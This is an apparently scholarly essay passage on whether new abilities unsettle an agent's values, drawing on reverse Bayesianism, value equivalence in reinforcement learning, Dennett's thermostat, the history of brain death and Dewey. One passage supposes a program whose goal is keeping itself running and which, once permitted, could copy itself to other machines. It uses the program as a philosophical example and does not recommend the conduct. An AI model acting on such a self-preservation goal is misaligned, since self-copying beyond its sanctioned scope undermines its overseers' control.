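When an ordinary Bayesian learns that some states are impossible, the remaining states keep their relative probabilities, so one that was twice as likely as another still is. Karni and Vierø's rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, applies the same idea when the list of states grows. The old states, or the events they have turned into, keep their relative probabilities.

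Suppose the patient's probabilities for her four states were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. After she hears of the third medicine, the four events still have those probabilities. But the rule allows any division of the 0.4 between the state in which the third medicine works and the state in which it fails. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesians are in the same position, since Bayesian theory doesn't specify where an agent's first probabilities should come from.

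Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, work out what else the agent would need to know. If the new medicine's success is independent of the old medicines', its overall chance of success is enough. With a 60% chance, each event divides in the ratio 60 to 40:

| Which old medicines would cure her | Before | Third would cure her too | Third would fail |
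|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Only the first | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Their own examples show when independence is reasonable. Whether drilling for gas by fracking contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with whether a shipment of liquefied gas catches fire. Whether someone catches HIV from a shared needle is related to whether they would catch it from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. Medicines for a single illness are probably more like the second pair. If so, the patient also needs the correlation ρ between the new medicine's success and each old state. For an old state with probability *p* and a new medicine that works with probability δ, the chance that both hold is

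δ*p* + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)*p*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.4, δ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.36 instead of 0.24.

A new consequence takes probability away from all the old states. If each of the two medicines has an independent 10% chance of making the patient deaf, each old state keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its probability. The five new states share the remaining 0.19.

Sometimes an agent discovers a split and learns something about it at the same time. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) imagines a patient who thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has turned out to be two diseases, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2. If he would have given the two variants equal shares of C's probability, A rises to 4/7, B rises to 2/7 and C falls to 1/7. If he would have put nearly all of it on C2, C falls to nearly zero.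 Only the ratio of A to B is sure to stay the same, since nothing he has learned favors one over the other. Piermont also shows that evidence that cuts across every event the agent had in mind can change its beliefs almost without limit.

Some discoveries connect an act and a consequence that people already knew about. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. Karni and Vierø treat the later discovery that the bowls helped spread the disease as a new *link*. Such a discovery gives some probability to states that had seemed impossible, without splitting any existing state.

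Discoveries can also remove states. Karni, Vierø and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) describe an injured athlete who believes that a painkiller gives her an even chance of competing next month. She then learns that it is so addictive that taking it would prevent her from competing next month, and might prevent her from ever competing again. The discovery adds a consequence and makes one of her old states impossible. This is consistent with the proof, which covers the states that actions can separate but leaves open which of them an agent should believe in.

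### A new road that splits nothing

A new act can divide every state, as a third medicine does in Karni and Vierø's scheme, or none, as in an example that Garrabrant and colleagues use for another purpose. A driver can take a seaside road or a highway, and the numbers measure how much she likes each result. The seaside road makes her late in rain and has a good view only in sunshine. She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather.

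| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The seaside road already separated all three kinds of weather, so there was nothing left to split. The country road couldn't have split them anyway, because its row is the same for all three and, unlike soaking, it doesn't make any other action more informative.

Her best choice changes anyway. She used to take the highway in rain and had no reason to prefer the highway or the seaside road under cloud, but now the country road is best in both. She will never have a reason to take the highway again. On a day that is sure to be sunny or cloudy, the seaside road used to be at least as good as the highway, however unlikely the sun was. Now it is worth taking only if the chance of sun is more than one half. Somebody who watched her drive might think she liked the sea less,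 although the numbers in her first two rows haven't changed. So a change in an agent's behavior after it gains an ability isn't enough to show that its values, or the distinctions they rest on, have changed.

Karni and Vierø can make the same point in their own terms. They would count a state in which the country road floods as conceivable. But the driver is certain that the road won't flood, so she gives that state probability zero and still takes three states seriously.

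Garrabrant and colleagues use the driver to introduce *morphisms*, which relate one table to another. A morphism sends each act in the old table to an act in the new one, and each state in the new table back to a state in the old one, so that the outcomes match. For the driver, rain goes back to rain and sun to sun. For the robot with the soaking test, live seeds and dead seeds both go back to the one class of sound-looking seeds, and the mapping doesn't single out either as that class's true successor. These mappings let us check any claim about the new classes against the old ones.

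### How much a model has to get right

The two-line proof works for other things besides states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to whole world models. An agent uses its model to evaluate *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each state. One step of such an evaluation computes

*T*_π *v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S′*)],

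where *A* is the action that policy π chooses in state *s*, *r* is the reward, *S′* is the next state, *v* is an estimate of how good each state is, and γ is a discount on the future. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if they give the same answer for every policy and function in those sets. Grimm and colleagues argue that nothing else about a model should count as a difference, which is more or less Peirce's maxim for people who build models.

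If the robot will never consider a policy that involves soaking, a model in which soaked seeds catch fire is as good as the correct one. Once it considers soaking, that model no longer qualifies. In general, the more policies and functions a model must get right, the fewer models qualify. If a model must get all of them right, only the perfect model qualifies, and if the agent has no room to store a perfect model, none does.

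Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the choice narrows. Suppose there are |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, the agent knows the rewards, and the model must be right about *m* policies and *k* functions, none of them redundant. Then the number of independent ways in which a qualifying model can still vary is at most

|*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*).

Here *m* can't exceed the number of actions, and *k* can't exceed the number of states. With three states and two actions, *m* = 2 and *k* = 3 bring the bound to zero. But an agent can't determine what one action does by getting better at predicting the effects of others, so if the policies cover only one action, *m* is 1 and the bound never drops below nine, whatever functions one adds.

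A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) showed in *Proper Value Equivalence* that even an agent able to do everything would not have to care about every detail of the world. They required only that a model give the right long-run reward for each policy. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and any of them is good enough to find a policy that is best in the real environment. Such a model can, for example, be completely wrong about the background of an image if the background never affects the reward. But they took the rewards as settled, so their result can't help us find out what the agent values.

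*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent good enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that one can recover the model from the agent's policy. Better performance or more complicated goals require a more accurate model. The error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how much planning the goals need, so goals that need four times as much planning halve the error. An agent that can do more therefore has to draw finer distinctions, at least where they bear on its goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, though the model one can recover from them is less exact.

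### Agents that discover what they can do

Most systems built for changing abilities keep the list of states fixed. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that learns to grasp with two fingers and then gets two more, or loses one. They allow for gaining actions, losing them, and exchanging some or all of them, but every stage has the same states, so no state can split. Their system represents an action by the change of state it produces, so two actions with the same effects get the same representation.

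*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) describes an agent with a table that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. When the agent gains an action, it adds a row of zeros for it and keeps its old estimates. If the seed robot worked this way, its table would have a single column for all sound-looking seeds. The new entry for soaking would settle at an average over live and dead jars, and the robot would never learn that the jars differ.

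Language models can start a new action from something slightly better than zeros. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) initially makes a new action about as likely as the words that describe it, so the model starts with whatever it has learned from people about what such an action is for.

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead hold the actions fixed while the agent discovers states it had never conceived of. The agent adds each new state to its list and provisionally gives it the average value of the states it already knows. They prove that such an agent learns about as efficiently as the best methods that know every state from the start, provided that undiscovered states are very probably no better than the average known one. A robot that learns to soak seeds gains a new action and new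 states together, so its table needs both a new row and new columns.

An agent may also be unaware of some of its own actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) models this with a special "explore" action that sometimes reveals another one. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) adds that whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on how likely it is to find a remaining useful action after a given number of failed attempts. For a robot, such an action is often a useful sequence of basic movements. It seems better to count only the sequences an agent knows how to choose as part of its repertoire, so that discovering one is a gain in ability. If every sequence counted, the robot could have soaked seeds all along, and the discovery would have added nothing. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can turn the dial to every number in it, but few people would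 call him able to open the safe.

An agent may know about an action and never take it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes that the sun won't rise otherwise. Every sunrise confirms the belief. The tribe could skip the ritual on any morning, and doing so would distinguish a world in which the sunrise depends on the ritual from one in which it doesn't. The two worlds are therefore in different classes, though the tribe may never find out which one it lives in. The classes depend on what an agent could do, so they can separate worlds that its experience so far has not.

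### Which gains split a class

These gains usually split a class:

- A new test or sensor. It splits nothing if the old actions already marked every difference it marks, as with a second scale of the same kind.
- An action that changes what the old actions reveal, even if it reveals nothing itself. Soaking is the example, and one can find such cases only by trying the new action in sequence with the others.
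- A way to separate things that always went together. People who had only fruit and sugar couldn't choose sweetness without the energy that came with it, until chemists made sweeteners that supply almost none. If marking a difference requires revealing it, this counts only when the agent can also tell the results apart, which the robot with the lamp could not.

These gains usually leave the classes as they were:

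- A shortcut for a sequence the agent could already perform. It can split a class if it works where the sequence fails, or has side effects that the sequence lacks.
- An option with the same outcome in every state, such as the country road, unless it works like soaking.
- A second copy of something the agent already has. The exception is when using both at once does something new: two cameras can judge distance in a way that one fixed camera can't.
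- Speed alone. It matters if the thing under test changes while the agent is working, or if a sequence used to take too long to finish. Someone with quicker hands, for instance, might finish testing the hundred-coin drinks machine before the shop closes.

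## Deciding whether a new ability has unsettled a value

To find out whether a new ability has unsettled a value, one has to compare the classes that the agent's repertoire supports before and after the gain in ability, and do the same for the outcomes that the agent may face. A change in the agent's behavior doesn't show that a value has been unsettled, as the example of the driver on the country road made clear. Splitting one class into two doesn't show it either, because people often learn to tell things apart without caring about the difference.

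### Four possible results

| What the gain does | Example | Effect on the value |
|---|---|---|
| Splits no class and adds no outcome | The robot gets a second scale | None |
| Splits a class, but the agent values outcomes that stay the same | A patient hears of a third medicine, which will either cure her or fail | The old numbers still apply |
| Splits a class that the value treated as one thing | The robot learns to soak seeds | Nothing ranks the parts |
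| Adds an outcome unlike any before | A new medicine can cure the patient but leave her deaf | There is no number for the new outcome |

A new ability can add an outcome without splitting any class. If the builders gave the robot a kiln that turned the contents of any jar to charcoal, the kiln's row would have the same entry for every state, so no class would split. The robot would still need to know what charcoal is worth, and an observer who checked only the classes would miss this.

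A second scale and a third medicine cause no ontological crisis by de Blanc's definition, because the utility function stays well defined. The deaf patient clearly does face one, because her utility function assigns no utility to the new outcome. De Blanc suggests treating some crises as a single model in which only some states have utilities and the agent has to work out the rest.

The soaking robot is a less obvious case, since it does have a number. It gave 10 to every jar that looked sound. But suppose that four in five of those jars are alive. Then the old number was right on average for any pair of new numbers that satisfies

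0.8 × *u*(live) + 0.2 × *u*(dead) = 10.

Giving 10 to both kinds of jar satisfies this, as does giving 12.5 to live seeds and 0 to dead ones, or 5 to live seeds and 30 to dead ones. As long as the mix of jars stayed the same, all these pairs would have led to the same choices between sound-looking jars and mouldy ones. The old function therefore corresponds to infinitely many functions on the new states, some of which give live seeds a higher value than dead ones and some of which don't. This is a crisis by de Blanc's definition, even though the robot may still be able to output a number easily.

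### When a value carries over

The patient with three medicines has no such trouble, thanks to the assumption of Karni and Vierø that old utilities don't change. They call the axiom behind it *invariant risk preferences*. Let *C* be the list of consequences an agent knows about before its awareness grows, and *C′* the list afterwards. Take any two lotteries *p* and *q* whose prizes are all on both lists. The axiom requires that

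*p* is at least as good as *q* before, exactly when *p* is at least as good as *q* after.

If the new ability adds only new acts, the two lists are the same, and Karni and Vierø prove that a single utility function then works for both stages. One of their examples is the invention of option trading, which gave investors new ways to combine and spread risks, but the results were still gains and losses of money. An investor who preferred a sure $100 to an even chance of $250 could still prefer it.

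If the new ability adds a consequence, that consequence needs its own number. Suppose the patient gives 0 to a failed treatment and 1 to a cure. Being cured but deaf could get 0.7, or −2, or anything else. One could find the number by asking her for the lowest chance of an ordinary cure, with failure as the alternative, that she would accept in place of being cured but deaf for certain. If she says 70%, the number is 0.7. The theory requires her to have an answer but doesn't help her find it.

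Karni and Vierø also assume that a consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. This is reasonable for money, since $100 buys the same groceries whichever investment paid it, and for the patient's cure. But one of the robot's consequences was "a jar that looks sound", and it is very doubtful that this is worth the same whether the seeds are alive or dead.

To tell whether a value has survived a split, we can ask whether each outcome the agent valued before is worth the same in every part of the class that split. If it is, the old numbers carry over. If it isn't, and the agent already knows which part it prefers, the value was finer than the old classes and the new ability lets the agent act on it, as the dredge did for the collector of brilliant stones. If the agent has no answer, the value is unsettled.

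### Whether an ability can cause a crisis by itself

The problem for De Blanc's agent arose when it learned new physics. Suppose instead that a computer program has the goal of keeping itself running. It has a complete and correct theory of computers, including how to copy a program between machines, but it has permission to write only to its own machine. An administrator then lets it write to other machines, so it can start a copy elsewhere and shut down the original. Its theory hasn't changed, and no further fact about copying would settle whether this plan achieves the goal or defeats it. The goal "keep itself running" doesn't settle this either, because while the program was confined to one machine, it could keep running only by running on that machine.

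One good objection to calling this a crisis caused by ability is that old numbers can always carry over after a split, because an agent can give every part the number of the class it came from. De Blanc's agent can't do this, since its new model may contain no atoms at all, so the two kinds of change do differ. But copying the number makes the robot indifferent between live and dead seeds, and nothing in the robot's past supports indifference over a strong preference for live ones. Copying is one way to repair the value, and it needs a defense like any other repair.

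The other objection is that the ability only exposes an existing gap. The program could have asked in advance what it would prefer if it could copy itself. If it had no answer, its goal was already incomplete and the permission only made that matter; otherwise, the permission changes nothing. An agent that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions always has an answer, so no new ability could leave it unable to rank outcomes it already had in mind.

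The disagreement is about whether a value must have an answer to questions that the agent could never act on. A realist thinks the goal had a gap before the permission arrived. A pragmatist thinks there was no question for the goal to leave unanswered until then. Both agree that an observer would see the goal settle every decision the program faced and then stop doing so. The program could have run for years without trouble if the administrator had said no, so the ability seems to have caused the crisis, at least in the sense that a heavy truck causes a weak bridge to collapse.

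In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives a reason to be suspicious of the answers people give when asked what they want. A customer orders baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The customer wanted beans, but no particular number of them. Dennett adds that once people have stated a desire in more detail than they had in mind, they acquire an interest in getting exactly what they stated. So if someone asked the program in advance about copying, a prompt reply wouldn't prove that the goal already contained an answer, because the question might have created it.

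Dennett also thinks that sometimes there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has, as when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He insists that when and why this happens is still an objective matter. If he is right, it can be true of an agent that its value does not rank the two parts, however closely an observer looks.

### Dennett's thermostat

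The same essay also gives a reason to think the opposite, that gaining abilities makes meaning more definite. Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behavior people can reliably predict by treating it as rational. A thermostat barely qualifies. One might say it believes the room is too cold and wants to make it warmer, but it has no concept of heat, only a rule such as "if *A* is not *F* enough, do *K*". With a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

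Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that a building in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With every addition, fewer interpretations fit the device. Nobody could now attach it to a train and expect it to work. Eventually only one interpretation is left for practical purposes, though Dennett says the others remain logically possible.

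The thermostat example suggests that an agent's values may become clearer as it gains abilities, but it shows less about their original meaning than it may seem to. The simple thermostat could be interpreted as being about heat, the interpretation that survived, but also about water level. If the engineers had connected the same box to floats, valves and plumbing, it would have ended up just as definitely about water. The final meaning is therefore compatible with the original one but was not determined by it.

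Dennett thinks that even the simple thermostat had a belief about one particular boiler, because it was attached to that boiler. Changing that connection would have completely changed what its states meant, in the thin sense in which they meant anything. The additions leave the connection in place, so the old meaning survives, for the same reason that old classes never merge when an agent gains actions. It would be at risk if the engineers replaced the old connections.

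Richer meaning doesn't guarantee a settled value. The thermostat's new eye makes its states much more definitely about heating a room, but can also make the device's goal unclear. In a damp room at 20°C, the wall sensor registers the target temperature while the occupants shiver. The simple thermostat did the same thing whether it was meant to control the air temperature or their comfort. The improved one can respond to the difference, so if its designers haven't decided which it should control, it has the same problem as the soaking robot.

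### Ventilators and the definition of death

An invention did to the word "death" roughly what the eye does to the thermostat. For most of history, the heart, lungs and brain stopped working within minutes of one another. If the heart stopped, the brain failed for lack of blood. If the brain failed, breathing stopped, because the brain stem drives it, and then the heart stopped for lack of oxygen. Doctors checked for a pulse and breath, and had little reason to ask which failure was death itself and which were its causes or effects.

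During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, the anesthetist Bjørn Ibsen had students work in shifts, squeezing air by hand through tubes into the windpipes of patients who could no longer breathe. Many of the patients lived. Machines soon replaced the students, and hospitals began to ventilate people with severe brain injuries too. The heart has its own pacemaker and doesn't need a signal from the brain, so in some of these patients it kept beating after the brain had been destroyed. In 1959 two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 patients in a state they called "beyond coma". These patients had beating hearts but didn't respond to anything, had no reflexes and couldn't breathe unaided.

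Doctors were forbidden to abandon or kill the living and had different rules for the dead, but these rules didn't cover a warm body with a pulse and no working brain. If such a patient was alive, turning off the ventilator might be killing, and if the patient was dead, the nurses were caring for a corpse. In terms of the test, ventilation produced an outcome nobody had faced before, and it separated two conditions that the word "dead" had always covered together. The first human heart transplant, in Cape Town in December 1967, made the question urgent, because surgeons wanted hearts that had not gone long without oxygen.

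In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Patients met it if they were unaware of even the most painful stimuli, made no movements, took no breath during three minutes off the ventilator, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, which can imitate the condition. The committee gave two reasons for deciding to change the criterion, neither of which was a discovery about death. Such patients were a great burden on their families and on hospitals, and obsolete criteria could cause controversy when surgeons tried to obtain organs.

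American states then began to pass their own laws, starting with Kansas in 1970. The wording differed, so the same person might in principle have been dead in one state and alive in the next. In 1981 a presidential commission on medical ethics recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, and most states have since adopted it or something similar. Under the act, a person is dead if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of their entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped.

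The concept of death may have changed, or it may always have been ambiguous. The case for ambiguity is that before ventilators, anyone who met one of the two criteria in the 1981 definition very soon met the other, so the new law leaves almost every earlier verdict standing. The case for change is that law dictionaries of the time defined death as a total stoppage of the circulation of the blood. Mollaret and Goulon's patients were alive by that definition, and the Harvard committee reclassified such patients as dead.

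The commission took a third view. It held that death had always been the loss of the body's working as an integrated whole, and that doctors now had two ways to detect it. Brain death would then be a new test for the same condition. But some bodies that meet the tests for brain death still seem to be integrated to a considerable degree. With a ventilator and good nursing, they go on to digest food and heal wounds for weeks or months, and some have even sustained a pregnancy.

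People who accepted the same medical facts disagreed about whether the ventilated patients were dead, and some still do. A New Jersey law of 1991 exempts people with religious objections from the brain-based standard, so a person's religion can affect whether the law counts them as dead. If "dead" had meant that the heart had stopped, we would expect people to have agreed that the patients were alive, at least until somebody persuaded them to use the word differently. If it had meant that the brain had stopped, we would expect agreement that they were dead.

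The most likely explanation is that the old concept didn't settle the question and lawmakers did. The dictionary definitions were more exact than anyone's thinking had been, like the customer who names a number of beans. "Ambiguity" describes this better than "change", as long as it doesn't imply that one of the two readings was correct all along.

### Restarting the blood

The 1981 definition of death didn't end the trouble, partly because it uses the word "irreversible". Whether a stoppage is irreversible depends on what someone can do about it, and the definition doesn't specify who. A heart that stopped in 1920 had very probably stopped for good, but a defibrillator might restart an identical heart today.

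Surgeons have recently made this a practical problem. According to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the US transplant system has approved its first national policy on normothermic regional perfusion. The procedure begins after a family has decided to withdraw care from a patient with no hope of a meaningful recovery. After circulation ends, doctors declare the patient dead. Minutes later they attach an external pump to restore blood flow to the organs and keep them in better condition for transplant. Surgeons also block the arteries that supply the brain so that no blood returns to it.

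The rule in the headline is that doctors may not take vital organs from anyone who is still alive. Defenders of the procedure argue that it respects this rule because the patient's circulation had stopped permanently. Nobody was going to restart it for the patient's benefit, they say, and the pump runs only to preserve the organs. Opponents reply that the stoppage was plainly reversible, since doctors reverse it a few minutes later. They add that blocking the arteries guarantees the loss of brain function that would meet the law's other criterion for death. The new policy is supposed to protect donors, but NPR reports that its critics think it will do little for safety and doesn't address the ethical problems.

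If everyone leaves the patient alone, the difference between "nobody could restart the circulation" and "nobody will restart it" has no effect on what happens. The pump makes that difference matter, just as the ventilator made it matter whether the brain or the heart had stopped working. More measurements would not settle this dispute, because both sides can know exactly which arteries the surgeons blocked and how long the blood stopped flowing, and still disagree.

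### Dewey on ends and means

John Dewey (1859–1952), a pragmatist of the generation after Peirce, would not have seen any of this as a breakdown. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argues that an end is a consequence someone foresees and uses to guide what they are doing now, rather than a fixed goal they merely look for ways to reach. Ends are "forever coming into existence as new activities occasion new consequences". For example, people first shot at things, liked some of the results, and then made targets so that shooting would be more interesting.

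It follows that a wish isn't yet an end. People long dreamed of flying, but Dewey thinks this was only a fancy until they had studied how a bird, which is heavier than air, stays up in it. "Every gain in natural science makes possible new aims," he writes. For the collector who said she preferred a brilliant stone on the sea floor, the dredge is therefore more important than it first seemed, because it made it possible for her to have an aim rather than only a wish about the stones.

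New means can also change ends people already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log that would bridge it, but the log is narrow and her balance is poor. Getting to the lake now seems less attractive, and even less so when she notices a hungry-looking bear on the other side. Finding out what reaching the lake would involve has changed how much she wants to get there.

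This conflicts with invariant risk preferences, according to which new acts never change the ranking of familiar outcomes. Karni and Vierø could answer that "at the lake, unhurt" and "at the lake, with a broken leg" were different outcomes all along, and that the walker's ranking of those two never changed. This answer works, but if outcomes include how one got there, nearly every new means brings a new outcome. Before the invention of sound recording, an example Karni and Vierø mention, hearing a singer meant being in the room while she sang. If "hearing her" is one outcome, recording is just a new way to obtain it and the old numbers carry over. If hearing her in person and hearing a record are different outcomes, listeners had to work out what a record was worth. So values carry over most easily when people don't care how they get the result, which is largely true of money but much less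 so of music.

When the parts of a value favor different choices, Dewey expects a person to work out how much each part matters by thinking about the situation, not by looking inward. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man who usually prefers cheap, durable suits to stylish ones needs a suit for job interviews. His habits don't determine how much style should matter this time, so he has to decide by thinking about what the suit is for, and he may find out later that he decided badly. For Dewey, practical thinking normally works this way. He admits that it can't revise everything at once. A person has to keep caring about some things in order to judge the others, though he may question those things on another occasion.

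A person whose old priorities don't settle a question can still feel uneasy, try something and notice whether they like the result. The seed robot has only its utility function. It can learn which jars contain live seeds by soaking some, but it has no further reaction it could use to judge whether live seeds are better. So a new ability that would only give a person something to think about can leave a machine with no way to decide what to value, unless its designers give it another source of guidance, such as the people it works for.

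### How technology changes shared values

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) builds on Dewey to give an account of value change in whole societies. It treats values as tools that people use to evaluate situations, carry over from earlier experience, and partly share. A new technology can create what Dewey called an *indeterminate situation*, in which people feel that something is wrong before they can say what the problem is. Their immediate reaction conflicts with the values they have inherited, and they start to investigate.

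People may then reinterpret a value for the case in front of them, which van de Poel and Kudina call *value dynamism*. If the new interpretation spreads to other cases, it becomes *value adaptation*. If no existing value helps, a new one may develop, which is *value emergence*. Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate the first two with a woman who has to share four slices of bread with her brother. She decides that justice allows her three slices because she is much hungrier than he is. If she and many others keep reaching similar conclusions, the meaning of justice may change from equal shares to distribution according to need.

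Their clearest technological case is Google Glass, camera-equipped glasses introduced in 2013. Google assured buyers that they would control their own data, because privacy had come to mean control of information. But the objections came mostly from people around the wearers, in places like restaurants and locker rooms, who couldn't tell whether they were being recorded. Some called it the end of privacy, but it led to an argument about what privacy should cover, including whether people in public places can expect others not to observe them. This resembles the third result in the test. Controlling one's own records and going unrecorded by strangers had been easy to treat as one value, and the glasses made it possible to have the first without the second.

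The other cases are harder to classify. In 2014 European law recognized a right to be forgotten, which lets people demand the removal of some old material about them from the internet. Van de Poel and Kudina classify this as adaptation, but they concede that it could also be a new value, or an old one in a new setting, since a British law of 1974 already allowed some past criminal convictions to be disregarded. Sustainability is their example of emergence, although foresters in Germany were using the term in 1713. Van de Poel and Kudina devised these categories and still find it hard to say whether a value is new, so an outside observer should not expect a sharp line between a reinterpreted value and a new one that has replaced it.

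These three cases also can't show how often a gain in ability unsettles a value. Van de Poel and Kudina chose them to illustrate their framework, so all three involve technologies that did change values. Estimating the frequency would require a comparable list of inventions that changed none. The cases do show that people usually work out what a value now requires without abandoning it, as they did when they decided what privacy required of a person wearing a camera.

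### Which gains unsettle values, and how to tell

New abilities most clearly unsettle values when they separate things that people had valued together without having to choose between them. Ventilators separated two signs of death by allowing the heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. In vitro fertilization separated two parts of motherhood by allowing one woman to give birth to another's genetic child. Abilities that produce an entirely new outcome also unsettle values, but usually in a simpler way, since people at least know they have something new to evaluate. New ways to reach familiar results seem mostly harmless if people care only about the results. The evidence consists of a few well-known histories and some theory, so it supports claims about which kinds of ability are risky much better than claims about how risky they are.

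An observer can look for several signs. The most reliable is a disagreement that continues after everyone accepts the same facts. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient is dead and a better scan would settle it, their values are fine and they need the scan. If the scan makes no difference to the argument, the trouble is in the concept or the value. Van de Poel and Kudina's account suggests looking earlier, for unease that people can't yet explain, and they note that the tension may appear as public controversy without any individual feeling uncertain. (*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* puts more emphasis on the uncertainty that individuals experience.)

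Another sign is that people start to add qualifiers to words that never needed them. Nobody spoke of "brain death" or a "genetic mother" when there was only one way to be dead or to be a mother. The qualifier shows that speakers now have to specify something that used to go without saying. It doesn't show that they are in difficulty, since people adopted the terms "electric guitar" and "acoustic guitar" without any trouble.

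It is harder to tell whether an agent that shows no preference between two things values them equally or has no ranking at all. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose a gardener with room for one tree can't choose between an old apple tree and an old pear tree. If she valued them equally, offering her ten dollars to take the apple should decide it. If she still can't choose, she didn't value them equally, and her values don't settle the choice.

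The test can mislead an observer when the agent is a machine. A robot that copied the number 10 to both live and dead seeds would take whichever jar came with even a tiny bonus, so it would seem truly indifferent. It would show no hesitation or unease and have no one to disagree with. LessWrong's page on ontological crises warns that changes of this kind in a machine could go undetected until something goes wrong. The useful evidence is whether the people who chose the number had thought about dead seeds that look sound or had only pictured live ones.

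## Fixing meaning by what the agent can do now

The simplest reference repertoire is the set of actions the agent can take now. On this view, a value means whatever it contributes to those actions. For the robot with only a camera and a scale, "good" means "looks sound and weighs 40 g" until someone gives the robot another action.

The main advantage of this standard is that anyone can test what it implies. We can learn what the robot counts as good by putting jars in front of it and watching which ones it keeps. It would make the same choices if the seeds were dead, so by this standard it doesn't care whether they are alive.

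Conduct can also be better evidence about a desire than the words people use for it. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who is eating a cookie. She says that she wants some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. The way to the refrigerator is clear, and she stays where she is. They conclude that she does want milk, but that only certain kinds of milk would satisfy her desire. They infer this from what she is disposed to do, without relying on anyone's intuitions about whether a glass of spoiled milk would give her what she wants.

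The other merit is that we don't have to speculate about abilities the agent lacks. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) points out that if we add actions to those an agent is actually disposed to take, what its beliefs are about depends on which actions we add. The same goes for values. Nothing about the robot as it is now favors adding one test over another, yet the choice could change what "good" means. With a test for germination, "good" could come to mean "will sprout", while with a test for protein it could come to mean "nutritious", and a dead seed may be as nutritious as a live one.

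### The chicken and the caterpillar

Philosophers have developed a theory of this kind for beliefs, called *success semantics*. It began with a paragraph by Frank Ramsey in his symposium with Moore, *Facts and Propositions* (1927). Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He thought one could say that the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. The behavior is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. In general, any actions that are useful exactly when *p* is true could count as a belief that *p*.

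The chicken can do very little with a caterpillar, and this limits what its belief can be about. A cook with a small knife could do more:

| | Harmless | Poison in the skin | Poison all through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it | fed | ill | ill |
| Leave it | hungry | hungry | hungry |
| Skin it and eat the rest | fed | fed | ill |

Without the last row, the two poisonous kinds have identical columns, so the chicken can't believe that the poison is in the skin. Even "poisonous" is too exact for its behavior, and "will make me ill" fits better, because leaving the caterpillar alone would be just as useful if the danger were a germ. The cook's extra action supports a more specific belief. It also supports a more specific preference, because a cook can want the kind with poison in the skin more than the kind with poison all through.

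Ramsey offered this only for simple beliefs and set aside those people express in words. J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990. His principle, which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics*, is that a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees its resulting actions will fulfil the desires that motivate them.

Suppose an observer wants to interpret one of a boy's beliefs. When the boy is hungry, the belief leads him to the cupboard, and he gets something to eat only if there are cookies in it. When he wants to please his sister, he tells her to look there, and she is pleased only if there are cookies in it. When he wants to keep cookies from the dog, he shuts the cupboard door, which helps only if there are cookies inside. His desires and actions vary, but success always requires the same thing, so the boy believes that there are cookies in the cupboard.

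A trip to the cupboard also depends on the boy's other beliefs, such as which room it is in. Defenders of the theory treat this like a set of simultaneous equations. The same belief produces different actions in different combinations, and its content is whatever it contributes each time. This requires an agent that can act in many different ways, which the boy can and the chicken can't.

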